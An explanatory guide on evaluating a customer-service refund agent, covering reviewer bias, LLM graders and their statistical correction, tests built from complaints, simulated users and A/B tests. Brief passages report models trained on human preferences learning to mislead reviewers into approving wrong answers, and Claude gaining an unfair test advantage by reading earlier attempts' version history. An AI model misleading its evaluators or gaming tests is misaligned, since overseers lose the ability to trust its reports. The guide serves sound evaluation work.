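An agreement statistic is less reliable when it comes from few sessions. Huang and colleagues report that two labellers using Annotrace agreed on 91% of answers, with a kappa of 0.82. That is 20 of 22 answers, from six runs. Even if the 22 answers were independent, the true rate could be from about 72% to 97%. Both labellers were also language models, so the result is little evidence of whether people would agree, because two models may share a misunderstanding that a person would not.

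Human reviewers can share a blind spot too. If both of the shop's reviewers read only the messages, they will both wrongly pass the headphones session, and kappa will rise. Kappa measures only how much reviewers agree, so their labels still have to be checked against the facts.

For small and medium-sized companies, hamel.dev recommends having a single expert decide what counts as good, which removes disagreements between reviewers. But one person may still judge the same item differently the second time. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people judged whether a figure of speech in research papers was annoying, and each unknowingly saw 80 items twice. One gave the same label both times to 61 of them, and the other to 67. Whether a refund went to the right order is a less subjective question, but the shop should still give a lone expert some items twice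 without saying so.

### When to settle a disagreement

The shop's 30 split sessions are worth a second look, starting with which reviewer was harsher in each. If one reviewer were stricter overall, the count might be 27 to 3. The actual count was 18 to 12, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than a third of the time, so there is no clear sign that one reviewer is stricter.

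An expert can then sort the 30 by cause. In some, one reviewer missed a tool call, and the correct answer is obvious once somebody points it out. In others, the codebook allows both answers and needs a new rule. The shop should settle both kinds, especially if it owes a customer money or plans to use the session as a test case. It should keep the two original labels as well as the final one, because agreement calculated after a discussion doesn't show whether two people would agree without one.

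The remaining disagreements may be real differences of opinion. If one reviewer finds a refusal brisk and the other finds it rude, customers will probably differ too. A single label would hide that difference, so the shop might ask five people about such sessions and store the result as "three of five found it rude". For a factual question, such as whether an order number is correct, checking the database is better than taking a vote.

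### How reviewers go wrong

Some reviewers become less accurate during a session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined a public collection of image labels whose annotators averaged 94.9% accuracy, and found 18 annotators whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points from the first half to the second. Some appeared to have stopped trying, while others passed the attention checks and declined gradually. Large declines may be rare in a task as easy as naming the object in a picture, but reading traces is harder, so the shop should keep batches short and compare early verdicts with late ones.

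The order of sessions matters because reviewers more readily think of a label they have just used, which the guide to scientific imagery describes as availability bias. Reviewers' standards can also shift from one day to the next. One of the two people who judged figures of speech labelled 5.6% of the sentences from one group of papers annoying in the first batch, and 10.0% in the second batch on a different day. If the shop shuffled sessions from the old and new versions of its agent together, a stricter day would still lower the scores, but by about the same amount for both versions.

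A reviewer's expertise limits which errors they can catch, however hard they try. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people caught 82% of spelling mistakes and swapped digits, about 77% of figures copied from the wrong row or year, and only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for what to count. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth made no difference. The refund shop's reviewers would probably notice order 5180 instead of 5108 if the screen showed both, but might well approve a refund that misapplied the warranty rules. Someone who knows those rules should check the sessions that depend on them.

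Reviewers are also less reliable when they are short of time and the work looks convincing. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people three to ten minutes to judge answers from models before and after training on human preferences. The trained models were no better at the tasks, but the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about a long text and by 18.3% on programming problems. The shop's five minutes per session is within the study's time range.

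More recent evidence suggests that an AI's past successes add to the effect. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people took advice from a language model or a person. A record of helpful advice made the model more persuasive afterwards, but not the human advisers. Participants also rated the models as more persuasive, likeable and reliable. Beck and colleagues found no such effect when they made the first three suggestions all correct or all incorrect, perhaps because three were too few or because the suggestions were only figures, with no supporting argument. Even so, a reviewer who has just passed 40 good sessions from an agent may be a poor judge of the next one.

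Giving reviewers more time only partly solves the problem. The contractors who reviewed code for McAleese and colleagues had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each example. They still missed many bugs, partly because they wrote fewer comments than a model did and didn't know the code libraries involved.

### Suggested labels and critiques

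A language model could point out what the reviewer has missed. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model, CriticGPT, to write critiques of code. To get examples with known faults, they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than contractors working alone. Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. They often deleted comments and seldom added any. Their reviews were more comprehensive than those of unaided people, but contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints. CriticGPT's own critiques contained still more of these.

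CriticGPT also checked ChatGPT training answers that a first reviewer had rated "flawless". When it flagged a problem, a second reviewer who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Without critiques, second reviewers marked down only 6% of "flawless" answers. Some of that gap must come from faults the first reviewer missed. But the model had selected the answers with critiques as suspect, and reviewers may also have deferred to it, so the 18-point gap doesn't measure how much reviewers improved.

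Deference is easier to see in a task where the model has no special advantage. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, with or without suggestions from a model. Without suggestions, majority votes among five people supported only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 would have suggested. When people saw the suggestions, this rose to between 81% and 87%. They worked no faster but felt more confident. They also agreed with each other more, so a team tracking kappa would have thought quality had improved.

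The study shows that the new labels were no longer independent of the model. When Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against them, its score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1. One theme went from 4 appearances to 19, enough to change which problem a team would work on first. The study can't show that the new labels were worse, because the themes were a matter of interpretation.

Other experiments compared people's verdicts with known answers and found that accuracy depended on what the model showed them. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences that an AI fact-checker was unsure about. When they saw only the search results and quotations the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71% to 79% on sentences it had judged correctly. On sentences it had misjudged, their accuracy was 64%, not clearly different from the 62% reached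 without help. When they also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, their accuracy was between 84% and 86% where the AI was right, but significantly worse than that of unaided people where it was wrong.

The benefit disappeared with practice. By a later round, people from the same pool had become much better at checking facts unaided. Evidence alone no longer helped them, and evidence with reasoning, a verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A shop's regular reviewers resemble the practised group more than the beginners, so help that is useful in their first month may make them less accurate by their sixth.

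Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether a model's suggestions helped people answer the questions it was least confident about. People who saw the model's two likeliest answers, each with an explanation, got 38.3% right, compared with 28.4% without help. The model alone got 37.7%. People gained 17.4 points where the model was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 where it was wrong, so they mostly improved by copying correct suggestions. In a second design, the model broke each question into parts and asked people about the ones it was unsure of. This helped with finding facts and understanding long texts, but not at all with detecting deception. The researchers attribute this failure to the parts covering what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was being deceptive.

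Experienced people who know that the model can be wrong do somewhat better. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored teaching videos, then saw an AI's scores and could revise their own. The researchers told them to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, and had altered 26 of those scores by at least two points out of five. Given one altered score and one sound one, participants would agree less with the altered one about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seeing the AI's scores also reduced their average error from 0.87 to 0.73 points, but the person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which favours anyone who moved towards the AI's scores.

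The evidence supports pointing reviewers to the relevant parts of a case before showing them the model's conclusion. For the refund agent, that means highlighting the refund call and the customer's request without yet showing the model's judgment that they don't match.

### Keeping reviewers independent

The shop's review screen already hides automatic verdicts until reviewers have saved their own. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used the same order for labelling what sentences reveal about their speakers, and the model still caught details the labellers had missed, such as an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. The shop would keep both the first verdict and the final one. If reviewers change 12 of 200 verdicts after seeing the automatic ones, an expert can read those 12 and count how many changes were improvements. But this order saves reviewers no time, because they have to read every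 session before getting any help.

Reviewers may also take less care with the first verdict if they know a suggestion will follow. To find out, the shop can withhold suggestions from a random quarter of sessions and tell reviewers before each session whether they will get one. Suppose after four weeks reviewers have failed 19% of 200 sessions without suggestions and 14% of 600 sessions with them, counting only first verdicts. The five-point difference has a margin of error of about six points, so the shop should continue the test. If the difference is still five points after 12 weeks, the margin will be about 3.5 points, and the shop can conclude that expecting help makes reviewers miss faults.

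The shop can measure reviewers' accuracy directly by planting sessions it has already checked. Each week it can add a few old sessions with confirmed faults and a few known to be good, and attach a wrong suggestion to some of each. Reviewers should know that planted sessions exist but not which ones they are. If reviewers catch 14 of the first 20 faulty sessions, their true catch rate is probably between 48% and 85%, so the shop needs several months of results before it judges any individual. It must also leave planted sessions out of its failure rate.

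As with the dissatisfaction detector, the total can be more trustworthy than the individual verdicts. If 15% of sessions are faulty, reviewers who catch 80% of those and wrongly fail 5% of good sessions will fail about 16% of all sessions. That is close to the true rate, but about a quarter of the failed sessions will be good. The shop should therefore check those verdicts again before using them to refund customers or build test cases.

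Safeguards need testing too, because even sensible ones can make reviewers less accurate. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts meant to make people think harder about an AI's plan. People whose prompt drew attention to the plan's assumptions were worse at judging whether it contained errors than people who got no prompt. People asked "what if" questions did slightly better than those who got no prompt.

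A model used as the second reviewer can also be swayed by the first reviewer's label. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026), GPT-4.1, an older model, classified 219 messages with 76% accuracy on its own and 68% when it saw a wrong earlier label. A model that gives a second opinion should therefore not see the first reviewer's label.

Finally, the shop should record who or what set each label. Annotrace stores whether an answer came from a person or a model, never lets a suggestion overwrite a person's decision, and credits an edited suggestion to the person who edited it. That last rule loses some information, because a reviewer who changes one word of a suggestion has not judged the session independently. The shop should also store whether the reviewer had seen a suggestion, which model made it, and the reviewer's verdict before and after seeing it. Then, when the shop tests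 how well a model agrees with people, it can leave out every label that model influenced.

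## Turning complaints into tests and automatic graders

A week after the session, the headphones customer notices the wrong refund and writes to the shop again. Staff can correct the refund in a few minutes, but the next version of the agent may make the same mistake. To check for the mistake before customers encounter it, the shop can turn the complaint into a test case, which is a stored task with a way to decide whether the agent passes or fails.

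### From one complaint to a test case

In its guide to testing agents, Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. It suggests checking the bug tracker and support queue, and beginning with the failures that affect users most. A small set is enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. If an agent passes 80% of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 11 points, so a much larger set is needed to detect progress in a mature agent that improves by two or three points at a time.

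For each complaint, the shop first checks whether the agent failed. It finds the original session through the customer's number and compares the request with the refund call and the database. This customer is right, because the agent refunded order 5180. Another customer with the same complaint might be waiting on a slow bank.

The shop then decides whether the complaint describes a fault or a personal wish. It can use a definition that Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote for their 2026 study. A complaint matters to everyone if it identifies a factual error, a logical flaw, a safety problem or missing crucial information, but not if it concerns taste or one user's circumstances. A refund on the wrong order is a fault for any customer, whereas a request for shorter messages is a wish that the agent can follow for that customer alone. The shop can also turn a complaint about a correct refusal into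 a test, which the agent passes by refusing again.

To rebuild the starting state, the shop copies the two orders and the policy into a test database, replacing personal details with invented ones. It also has to keep the test's date fixed. If the test used the current date, the headphones would pass the 30-day limit in about three weeks, and the right answer would change from a refund to a refusal. Every run needs a fresh copy of the database, because a refund left over from the previous run would make the headphones look already refunded. Leftovers can also give an agent an unfair advantage, as happened in some of Anthropic's internal tests when Claude read the version history of earlier attempts.

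Next comes the pass condition, together with a counter-case in which the opposite conduct is right.

| | Test from the complaint | Counter-case |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's request | Money back for crackling headphones | Money back for a cracked phone case |
| Orders on file | 5108, headphones, $60; 5180, phone case, $24 | The same |
| Pass condition | One new refund, $60 on order 5108, and a closing message that matches it | One new refund, $24 on order 5180, and a closing message that matches it |

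Without the counter-case, an agent that always refunded the more expensive item would pass. A third test could make the headphones 45 days old, so that the agent has to refuse the refund. When Anthropic taught Claude when to search the web, it needed tests where Claude should search and tests where it shouldn't, and it took many rounds of changes to find the balance between too many searches and too few.

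Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. The shop can check this by having two experts grade the same ten runs, including some awkward ones. If the agent asks "Do you mean order 5108?" and the test ends there, one expert may pass the agent for being careful and the other may fail it because no money moved. The shop would then have to add the customer's answer to the test.

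Anthropic also advises checking the result rather than a fixed sequence of steps, because agents often find valid approaches that the test's designer didn't foresee. For example, the refund agent may read the policy before or after looking up the orders. But if the shop's rules require a step, such as proof of identity before any refund, the test should check for it.

A new test should be checked on a known correct run, which should pass, and on the original faulty run, which should fail. If a strong agent fails a task in all of many attempts, Anthropic suspects a fault in the task before one in the agent. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on one benchmark, partly because the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". It scored 95% after the benchmark was repaired and the agent was given a less restrictive setup.

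The shop should run the finished test more than once on every change. If the agent swaps the two order numbers in 3% of runs, a single run would miss the fault 97% of the time, while a hundred runs would catch it at least once about 95% of the time. Succeeding consistently is also harder than succeeding once. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts would pass three in a row only about 42% of the time.

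### Tests that fit the old agent too closely

Zapier, which sells software for automating office work, built tests from users' failures and found that the tests could be misleading. *Turning Fails into Features* (Wilinski and Balocco, 2025) describes how the company stores traces in the same format the running agent uses. Staff can then turn a failure into a test with little work, ideally one click, and the test can use a recorded tool result instead of making a real call.

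Most of Zapier's early tests checked only the agent's next step, such as whether it called the right tool with the right arguments. Stronger models later scored worse than the old one because the tests came from the old model's traces and failed models that reached the same goal by another route.

Zapier therefore began letting the agent finish the whole task before grading the result, the tool calls and anything the agent produced. It ran these tests in synthetic copies of users' accounts so that a test wouldn't send a customer's email a second time. For some cases, a person wrote down what the grader should look for, such as whether the agent tried again after an unexpected calendar error. These longer tests could take up to an hour. The talk includes no measurement of how much better they were, but the cause of the earlier problem is clear enough to take seriously.

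Next-step tests are still useful for checking the repair of a known fault. The refund shop could give the agent the first three steps of the headphones session and check only the order number in its next refund call. This test is small enough that the shop could run it a hundred times before each release and run the complete test less often.

Zapier and Anthropic both separate tests of what the agent already does well from tests of what it still does poorly. The agent should pass nearly all of the first group, so any drop in that pass rate is a warning. A harder test can move into the first group once the agent passes it reliably.

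### The dispute over what complaints are worth

A team with thousands of complaints can't write a test for each by hand. It might instead give each complaint to a model and ask for a better answer. Researchers disagree about how much the wording of the complaint helps.

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* took conversations in which users had complained and used GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model than most of the original chatbots, to write two new answers for each. One was based only on the original request, and the other also used the chatbot's original answer and the complaint. A reward model, which scores answers as a substitute for human preference, scored the answer that used the complaint higher in 19% of cases when it was given only the request, and in 48% when it was also given the complaint.

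The researchers also trained two small models on 20,000 answers of each kind. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 longer, more complex questions from WildBench.

| Conversations and model trained | MT-Bench, without and with complaints | WildBench, without and with complaints |
|---|---|---|
| LMSYS, Vicuna | 6.53 and 6.68 | 28.7 and 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral | 5.87 and 5.86 | 49.0 and 41.5 |
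| WildChat, Vicuna | 6.38 and 6.86 | 28.0 and 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral | 5.77 and 6.32 | 51.7 and 31.8 |

Using the complaints helped in three of four cases on the short questions and hurt in all four on the complex ones. The paper suggests that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

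Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that complaints do help, but that the graders fail to detect the improvement. To create answers with known errors, they took the answers of OpenAI's o3 to 500 hard questions and had a model spoil each one in four ways: reversing cause and effect, omitting something crucial, swapping a name or number, or inverting some logic. In one example, the condition is deleted from a database command, so the command erases every account instead of only the inactive ones. The model also wrote a short complaint about each error in the style of a hurried user. A large and a small model then tried to improve the answers, with and without the complaint. The researchers repeated this with 1,000 complaints from real conversations.

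| Share of answers that resolved the issue | Without the complaint | With the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled answers, large model | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Spoiled answers, small model | 49.2% | 80.8% |
| Real conversations, large model | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, small model | 26% | 53% |

A complaint that said only "Wrong" raised scores on the spoiled answers by about 3 points for the large model and 10 for the small one. A thumbs-down can therefore help a model that gets another attempt, though much less than an explanation does.

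The researchers then gave a grader both improved answers without showing it the complaint. In the real cases mentioned earlier, where only the answer written with the complaint had resolved the issue, the grader preferred that answer 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. On the spoiled answers, it preferred the answer written with the complaint 55% and 81% of the time, respectively.

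The grader could detect the errors in easier comparisons, choosing an original answer over a copy containing errors at least 96% of the time. It did much worse after a model had rewritten both answers, apparently because better style in one outweighed a corrected fact in the other.

The results on real conversations are less reliable than those on spoiled answers. Another model judged whether an answer had resolved the issue, and its agreement with a person (Cohen's kappa) was 0.81 on the spoiled answers but only 0.24 on the real ones. Some answers counted as the only one to fix the issue may therefore not have fixed it, and the grader may have been right to reject them. The check also favours the model that had read the complaint, because it tests whether an answer does what the complaining user wanted. The grader's results on the large model's spoiled answers, where it chose the repaired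 answer only 55% of the time, are better evidence of a blind spot.

The reply also leaves part of the earlier result unexplained. A grader that isn't shown the complaint may well miss the repair, which fits the 19%. But answers that used the complaint still won only 48% of the time when the reward model was shown it. The two studies also used different complaints. Don-Yehiya and colleagues kept only the 47.9% that a model judged relevant to other users, and a person who checked 165 of these decisions found 86% correct. The earlier study kept all the complaints, so it also trained models on personal wishes, which could have made them worse at answering other people's questions. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so nobody has yet tested whether filtering would reverse the WildBench result.

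Both studies give the refund shop reason to sort complaints first and to include the fault in the pass condition. A grader checking whether the agent refunded the headphones doesn't have to identify the order number as important on its own. If the shop asks only which of two sessions is better, the grader may choose the one with the friendlier closing message.

### Calibrating a grader against reviewers

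A program can check an order number, but it can't judge whether a refusal was clear and polite. The shop can use a language model as an automatic grader for such questions. Anthropic suggests using a separate grader for each quality and letting graders answer "Unknown". It also recommends comparing the grades closely with experts' verdicts before relying on the grades.

Suppose the shop tests the grader on 200 sessions that its reviewers have already judged, 100 faulty and 100 good. It didn't use any of these sessions while writing the grader's instructions. The grader flags 75 of the faulty sessions and 5 of the good ones, so its sensitivity, the share of faulty sessions it flags, is 75%, and its specificity, the share of good sessions it passes, is 95%.

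The shop now runs the grader on all 20,000 of the week's sessions, and it flags 3,000, or 15%. These flags include false alarms and leave out the faults that the grader missed. If θ is the true share of faulty sessions, s the sensitivity and c the specificity, the flagged share q is

q = θ·s + (1 − θ)·(1 − c)

The first term is the faulty sessions that the grader catches, and the second is the good sessions that it wrongly flags. Solving for θ gives

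θ = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1) = (0.15 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.75 + 0.95 − 1) = 14.3%

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. The shop used the same correction for its dissatisfaction detector. A rate of 14.3% means about 2,857 faulty sessions. The grader catches 2,143 of them, misses 714 and wrongly flags 857 other sessions. The flagged total is close to the true number only because the misses and false alarms almost cancel out.

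They cancel out less well at other rates.

| True share of faulty sessions | Share the grader flags |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8.5% |
| 14.3% | 15% |
| 30% | 26% |

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an uncorrected grader makes bad systems look better than they are and good ones look worse. With this grader, the two kinds of error cancel out at a fault rate of 16.7%. The grader also understates every change, so if the shop cut faults from 30% to 5%, the flagged share would fall by only 17.5 points rather than 25.

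The corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 5.6 points, so the true rate is probably between 9% and 20%. Nearly all of this uncertainty comes from the 200 sessions used to measure the grader, so running the grader on more sessions would hardly reduce it. Lee and colleagues show that splitting the measurement sessions unevenly between good and faulty ones can help. Here, using 150 good sessions and 50 faulty ones would reduce the margin to about 5.0 points, because most sessions are good and an error in the false-alarm rate matters more than an error in the rate of missed faults.

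If reviewers had read 200 random sessions from that week, the failure rate they measured would have had a margin of error of about 4.9 points, so the grader does not improve this first estimate. Lee and colleagues also found no improvement from any of the seven graders they tried on human votes from Chatbot Arena, though a grader did beat human review alone on another benchmark.

The shop can do better by combining the two. Suppose reviewers read 200 random sessions and find 16% faulty. The grader flags 17% of those same sessions but only 15% of the whole week's, which suggests that the sample contained slightly too many faulty sessions. A method called PPI++ moves the reviewers' figure part of the way in that direction. For this grader the best fraction is about 0.67, so the estimate is

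16% + 0.67 × (15% − 17%) = 14.7%

Its margin is about 3.5 points. Reviewers alone would have to read nearly 380 sessions to match that. But the reviewed sessions have to be a random sample from the same week. The Rogan–Gladen correction lets the shop reuse old reviews even if the share of faulty sessions has changed, as long as the grader's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

### When the correction fails

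The formula divides by s + c − 1, which is 0.70 for the shop's grader and zero for a grader that flags good and faulty sessions equally often. With a sensitivity of 30% and a specificity of 75%, the divisor would be 0.05, and a change of one percentage point in the flagged share would move the estimate by 20 points. The estimate can also be negative, which is impossible for a real fault rate. If the shop's grader flagged only 4% of sessions, the formula would give −1.4%, because the grader should flag about 5% of sessions even if none were faulty. A negative estimate means that the fault rate is very low or that the measured specificity is wrong.

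A less visible failure occurs when the shop changes its agent but keeps the grader's old calibration. Suppose the new version writes more convincing messages, and the grader now catches only 55% of faulty sessions. The true fault rate rises from 14.3% to 17%, but the flagged share falls to 13.5%. Applying the old calibration to that share gives an estimated fault rate of 12.1%, so the agent appears to have improved even though it has become worse.

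Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal with two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Correcting both models' scores with the same sensitivity and specificity could rank the worse model higher, with a margin of error narrow enough to make the result look certain. The remedy is to have people judge some sessions from each version of the agent and measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each version.

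Researchers don't always have such labels. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a classifier's errors on pairs that involved AI reviewers of scientific papers, then applied the correction to pairs of human reviewers as well. This assumes that the classifier makes similar errors on both kinds of pairs, which the paper calls plausible but untested.

No formula can help if the faults are never counted. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) examined their company's agent for ordering food and drinks. In one batch of 100 test conversations, the automatic pass/fail check flagged nothing, while people confirmed 23 defects. In an earlier batch, the check had caught two of nine recurring problems.

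The language model that graded a set of 220 conversations noted a suspected bug in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. The grader could score only intent, personalization and "brand voice", and it scored 113 of the 114 under brand voice. Even a low score had no effect, because the final check responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In one conversation, a customer with items already in the cart mentioned a dairy allergy and asked to confirm the order anyway, and the grader recorded the problem under brand voice.

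These are small samples from one company, and a keyword search sorted the notes by topic. But the refund shop can easily check for the same problem. It should give the grader a separate question for each fault in its codebook, then run a few sessions with known faults, including the headphones refund, through the whole system. If none of them reaches the failure count, the shop needs to repair a broken connection, however sensitive the grader is.

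### Replaying sessions with simulated users

The headphones test needs little more than an opening message, but many complaints are about long conversations. The shop can't test a new version of the agent on these by just resending the customer's recorded messages, because they may not fit the new agent's replies. For example, the new version might ask "Which order do you mean?" when the next recorded message is "great, thank you". Instead, a language model can play the customer and respond to what the new agent does.

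In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built such tests from 11,260 recorded coding sessions. They kept sessions with several user messages, real code changes and a public repository, and dropped those whose main result depended on private passwords or live services. An agent then rebuilt the code as it stood at the start of each remaining session and wrote the checks. Only 109 sessions, just under 1%, became usable tests. The refund shop could probably keep a larger share of its sessions because it controls its own database, but only if it saves the relevant records when each session begins.

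After each turn, the simulated user in SWE-Together reads a summary of what the agent did and either sends a message or stays silent. Its instructions list what the real user wanted and what prompted each of their messages. To test whether it was convincing, four people looked at 156 pairs of sessions and tried to pick the one with the real user. They picked the simulated one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

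Although the simulated users sounded real, they expressed only 71% to 74% of what the original users had requested, by the paper's weighted measure. The pass conditions were also imperfect. When Wu and colleagues scored the code changes from the original sessions, only 73 of 93 passed. About a third of the unmet goals were things a code change can't show, such as explaining the cause of a bug before fixing it.

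*SWE-WhatIf* (November 2026) replaces the script with a list of the user's aims, the criteria for meeting each one, and the circumstances in which the user raised or dropped it. For example, if the real user objected because the agent saved its changes too early, the simulated user objects only if the new agent also saves too early.

The researchers tested this on 89 sessions. A language model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one in content and style. Replies from SWE-WhatIf scored 53.2 out of 100, compared with 51.3 for SWE-Together. When the simulators wrote three replies in a row, the scores fell to 44.9 and 40.4, so errors build up as a replay goes on.

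The researchers also tested whether the simulated users reacted to better conduct. They told one agent to repeat the actions the real user had objected to and another to avoid them, then scored each replay on how much of the work the agent finished and how many messages the user had to send. With SWE-WhatIf, the better-behaved agent won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. With SWE-Together, it won 55.6%, which could be due to chance. The two simulators also made different mistakes.

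| Share of replays in which the simulated user at least once… | SWE-Together | SWE-WhatIf |
|---|---|---|
| let the agent continue where the real user had stepped in | 96.1% | 5.6% |
| asked for work the real user never wanted | 44.9% | 52.2% |
| raised a request too early | 12.9% | 33.1% |
| left out a request that still applied | 35.4% | 21.3% |

A passive simulated user makes a bad agent look easy to work with, and one that keeps asking for extra work makes a good agent look demanding. A model labelled these errors, so the percentages are approximate. In a separate study, 16 people read replays of their own sessions and marked 49% of the simulated replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them and 13% as not like them. Several found the simulated replies too formal or wordy.

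Two of SWE-WhatIf's assumptions would cause problems at the refund shop. The simulated user reads every tool call, so a simulated headphones customer would object on seeing order 5180 in step 4, which the real customer couldn't see. The shop should show its simulated customers only the messages. The simulator also treats anything the real user didn't object to as acceptable. If it were built from the original session alone, it would accept a $24 refund on the phone case as what the customer wanted. The shop has to add the later complaint to the customer's aims and use the database check to decide whether the agent passed.

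## Comparing two versions of an agent by user ratings

Stored tests and simulated customers can show that a new version of the refund agent no longer swaps order numbers, but not whether real customers like it better. To find that out, the shop can run an A/B test, which assigns sessions or users at random to the old or new version during the same weeks and compares their ratings. This takes more work than comparing this month's ratings with last month's, but a sale or a courier strike could also change ratings between months. Random assignment spreads such influences over both versions.

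### Setting up the test

The team first has to decide whether to assign versions to users or to conversations. In their study of the coding agent OpenHands, Chen and colleagues randomly assigned a version to each new conversation, and that conversation kept its version if the user returned to it later. One developer could therefore use both versions in the same week. Assigning by conversation gives each version a similar mix of users. But someone who has just wasted an hour with the worse version may rate the next session harshly, whichever version runs it. The team also can't learn which version brings people back, since frequent users get both.

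Assigning each user to one version avoids these problems but can make the comparison less precise. Suppose each rater gives three ratings, and one person's ratings correlate at 0.5 because some people are generous and others never give five stars. If all three ratings are for the same version, the variance of the average is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2 times what the formula for independent ratings gives, so 300 ratings are only as informative as 150 independent ones. The team should then average each user's ratings and use the number of users as the sample size. In OpenHands, only 12.75% of those who rated anything rated more than one session, so little precision would have been lost. The refund shop should assign each customer to one version, so that the headphones customer who writes again a week later gets the same one.

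A test should run for whole weeks, because weekend customers may differ from weekday ones. The OpenHands tests ran for two to three weeks and collected at least 150 ratings per version. A team should set the end date in advance. If it checks the results ten times at equal intervals and stops at the first significant difference, two identical versions will appear to differ about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

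Sparse ratings are the main reason that tests take so long. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ, each version needs about

n = 2σ² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / Δ²

ratings, where σ is the standard deviation of the ratings. Suppose the refund shop switches to five stars, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and still gets 880 ratings a week, 440 for each version.

| Difference to detect | Ratings needed per version | Time at the refund shop |
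|---|---|---|
| 0.5 stars | 90 | Under 2 days |
| 0.2 stars | 565 | 9 days |
| 0.1 stars | 2,260 | 5 weeks |
| 0.05 stars | 9,040 | 21 weeks |

Detecting a tenth of a star takes over 100,000 sessions, because more than 95% of customers give no rating.

### Four tests on OpenHands

Chen and colleagues call their method PULSE. They applied it to more than 36,000 sessions by 15,000 users, and 1,747 of those sessions had ratings. Two of the four tests changed the language model behind the agent. Another had the agent write a task list at the start of complex jobs and show it to the user. The last changed whether the agent summarizes older parts of the conversation after 80 steps or after 120. These are the results from ratings alone, with 150 ratings per version.

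| Change | Difference in ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4 | +3.9% | −4.0% to +11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 | −7.5% | −13.6% to −1.3% |
| No plan to visible plan | +5.3% | −0.3% to +10.9% |
| Memory setting | +3.2% | −4.7% to +11.0% |

If the percentages are relative to the average rating of 4.07, a difference of 5% is about a fifth of a star. Only the interval for GPT-5 excludes zero. Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is of little use now, but the intervals show how imprecise a comparison based on 150 ratings is.

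The paper concludes that the choice of model matters more to users than the software around it. The ratings alone support this only weakly, since making the agent's plan visible raised them more than switching to Claude Sonnet 4 did. The paper also concludes that condensing the agent's memory earlier saves money, about half a cent per step in simulations, without making the experience worse. But the interval for the memory setting is wide enough to include a larger difference than the one measured between Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. In a separate benchmark check, the agent solved 16 of 22 problems with one setting and 15 with the other, but 22 problems are too few to rule out a difference of that size.

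The logs may help explain why users liked GPT-5 less. Users sent an average of 13.5 messages per session, compared with 19.2 for Claude Sonnet 4, and the agent pushed code to the shared repository in 45% of sessions, down from 61%. Chen and colleagues suggest that users were giving up. But signs that the agent had misunderstood the user also fell, from 28% of sessions to 18%. A language model looked for these signs in users' messages, so it may have found fewer just because users sent fewer messages. With the visible plan, messages fell by a similar amount, to 13.2 per session, though that drop could be due to chance, and ratings rose. A fall in messages is therefore poor evidence of success or failure until someone reads the sessions.

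### Ratings against benchmarks

The researchers also sorted the rated sessions into seven kinds of task and matched each kind with a benchmark. The differences for the change from Claude Sonnet 4 to GPT-5 were as follows.

| Kind of task | Change in users' ratings | Change in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated builds | +24.1% | +28.9% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | +7.5% | +1.8% |
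| Testing code | +4.0% | +21.8% |
| Administrative tasks | −4.6% | −0.8% |
| Fixing vaguely described problems | −6.1% | +15.8% |
| Web research | −7.8% | +14.6% |
| Writing code from scratch | −17.9% | +19.0% |

GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 on four of the seven kinds of task. Chen and colleagues describe the correlation between the benchmark and user-preference columns as weakly negative, reporting it as −0.18 in the table and −0.11 in the text. However, the correlation calculated from the numbers in the table is about +0.30.

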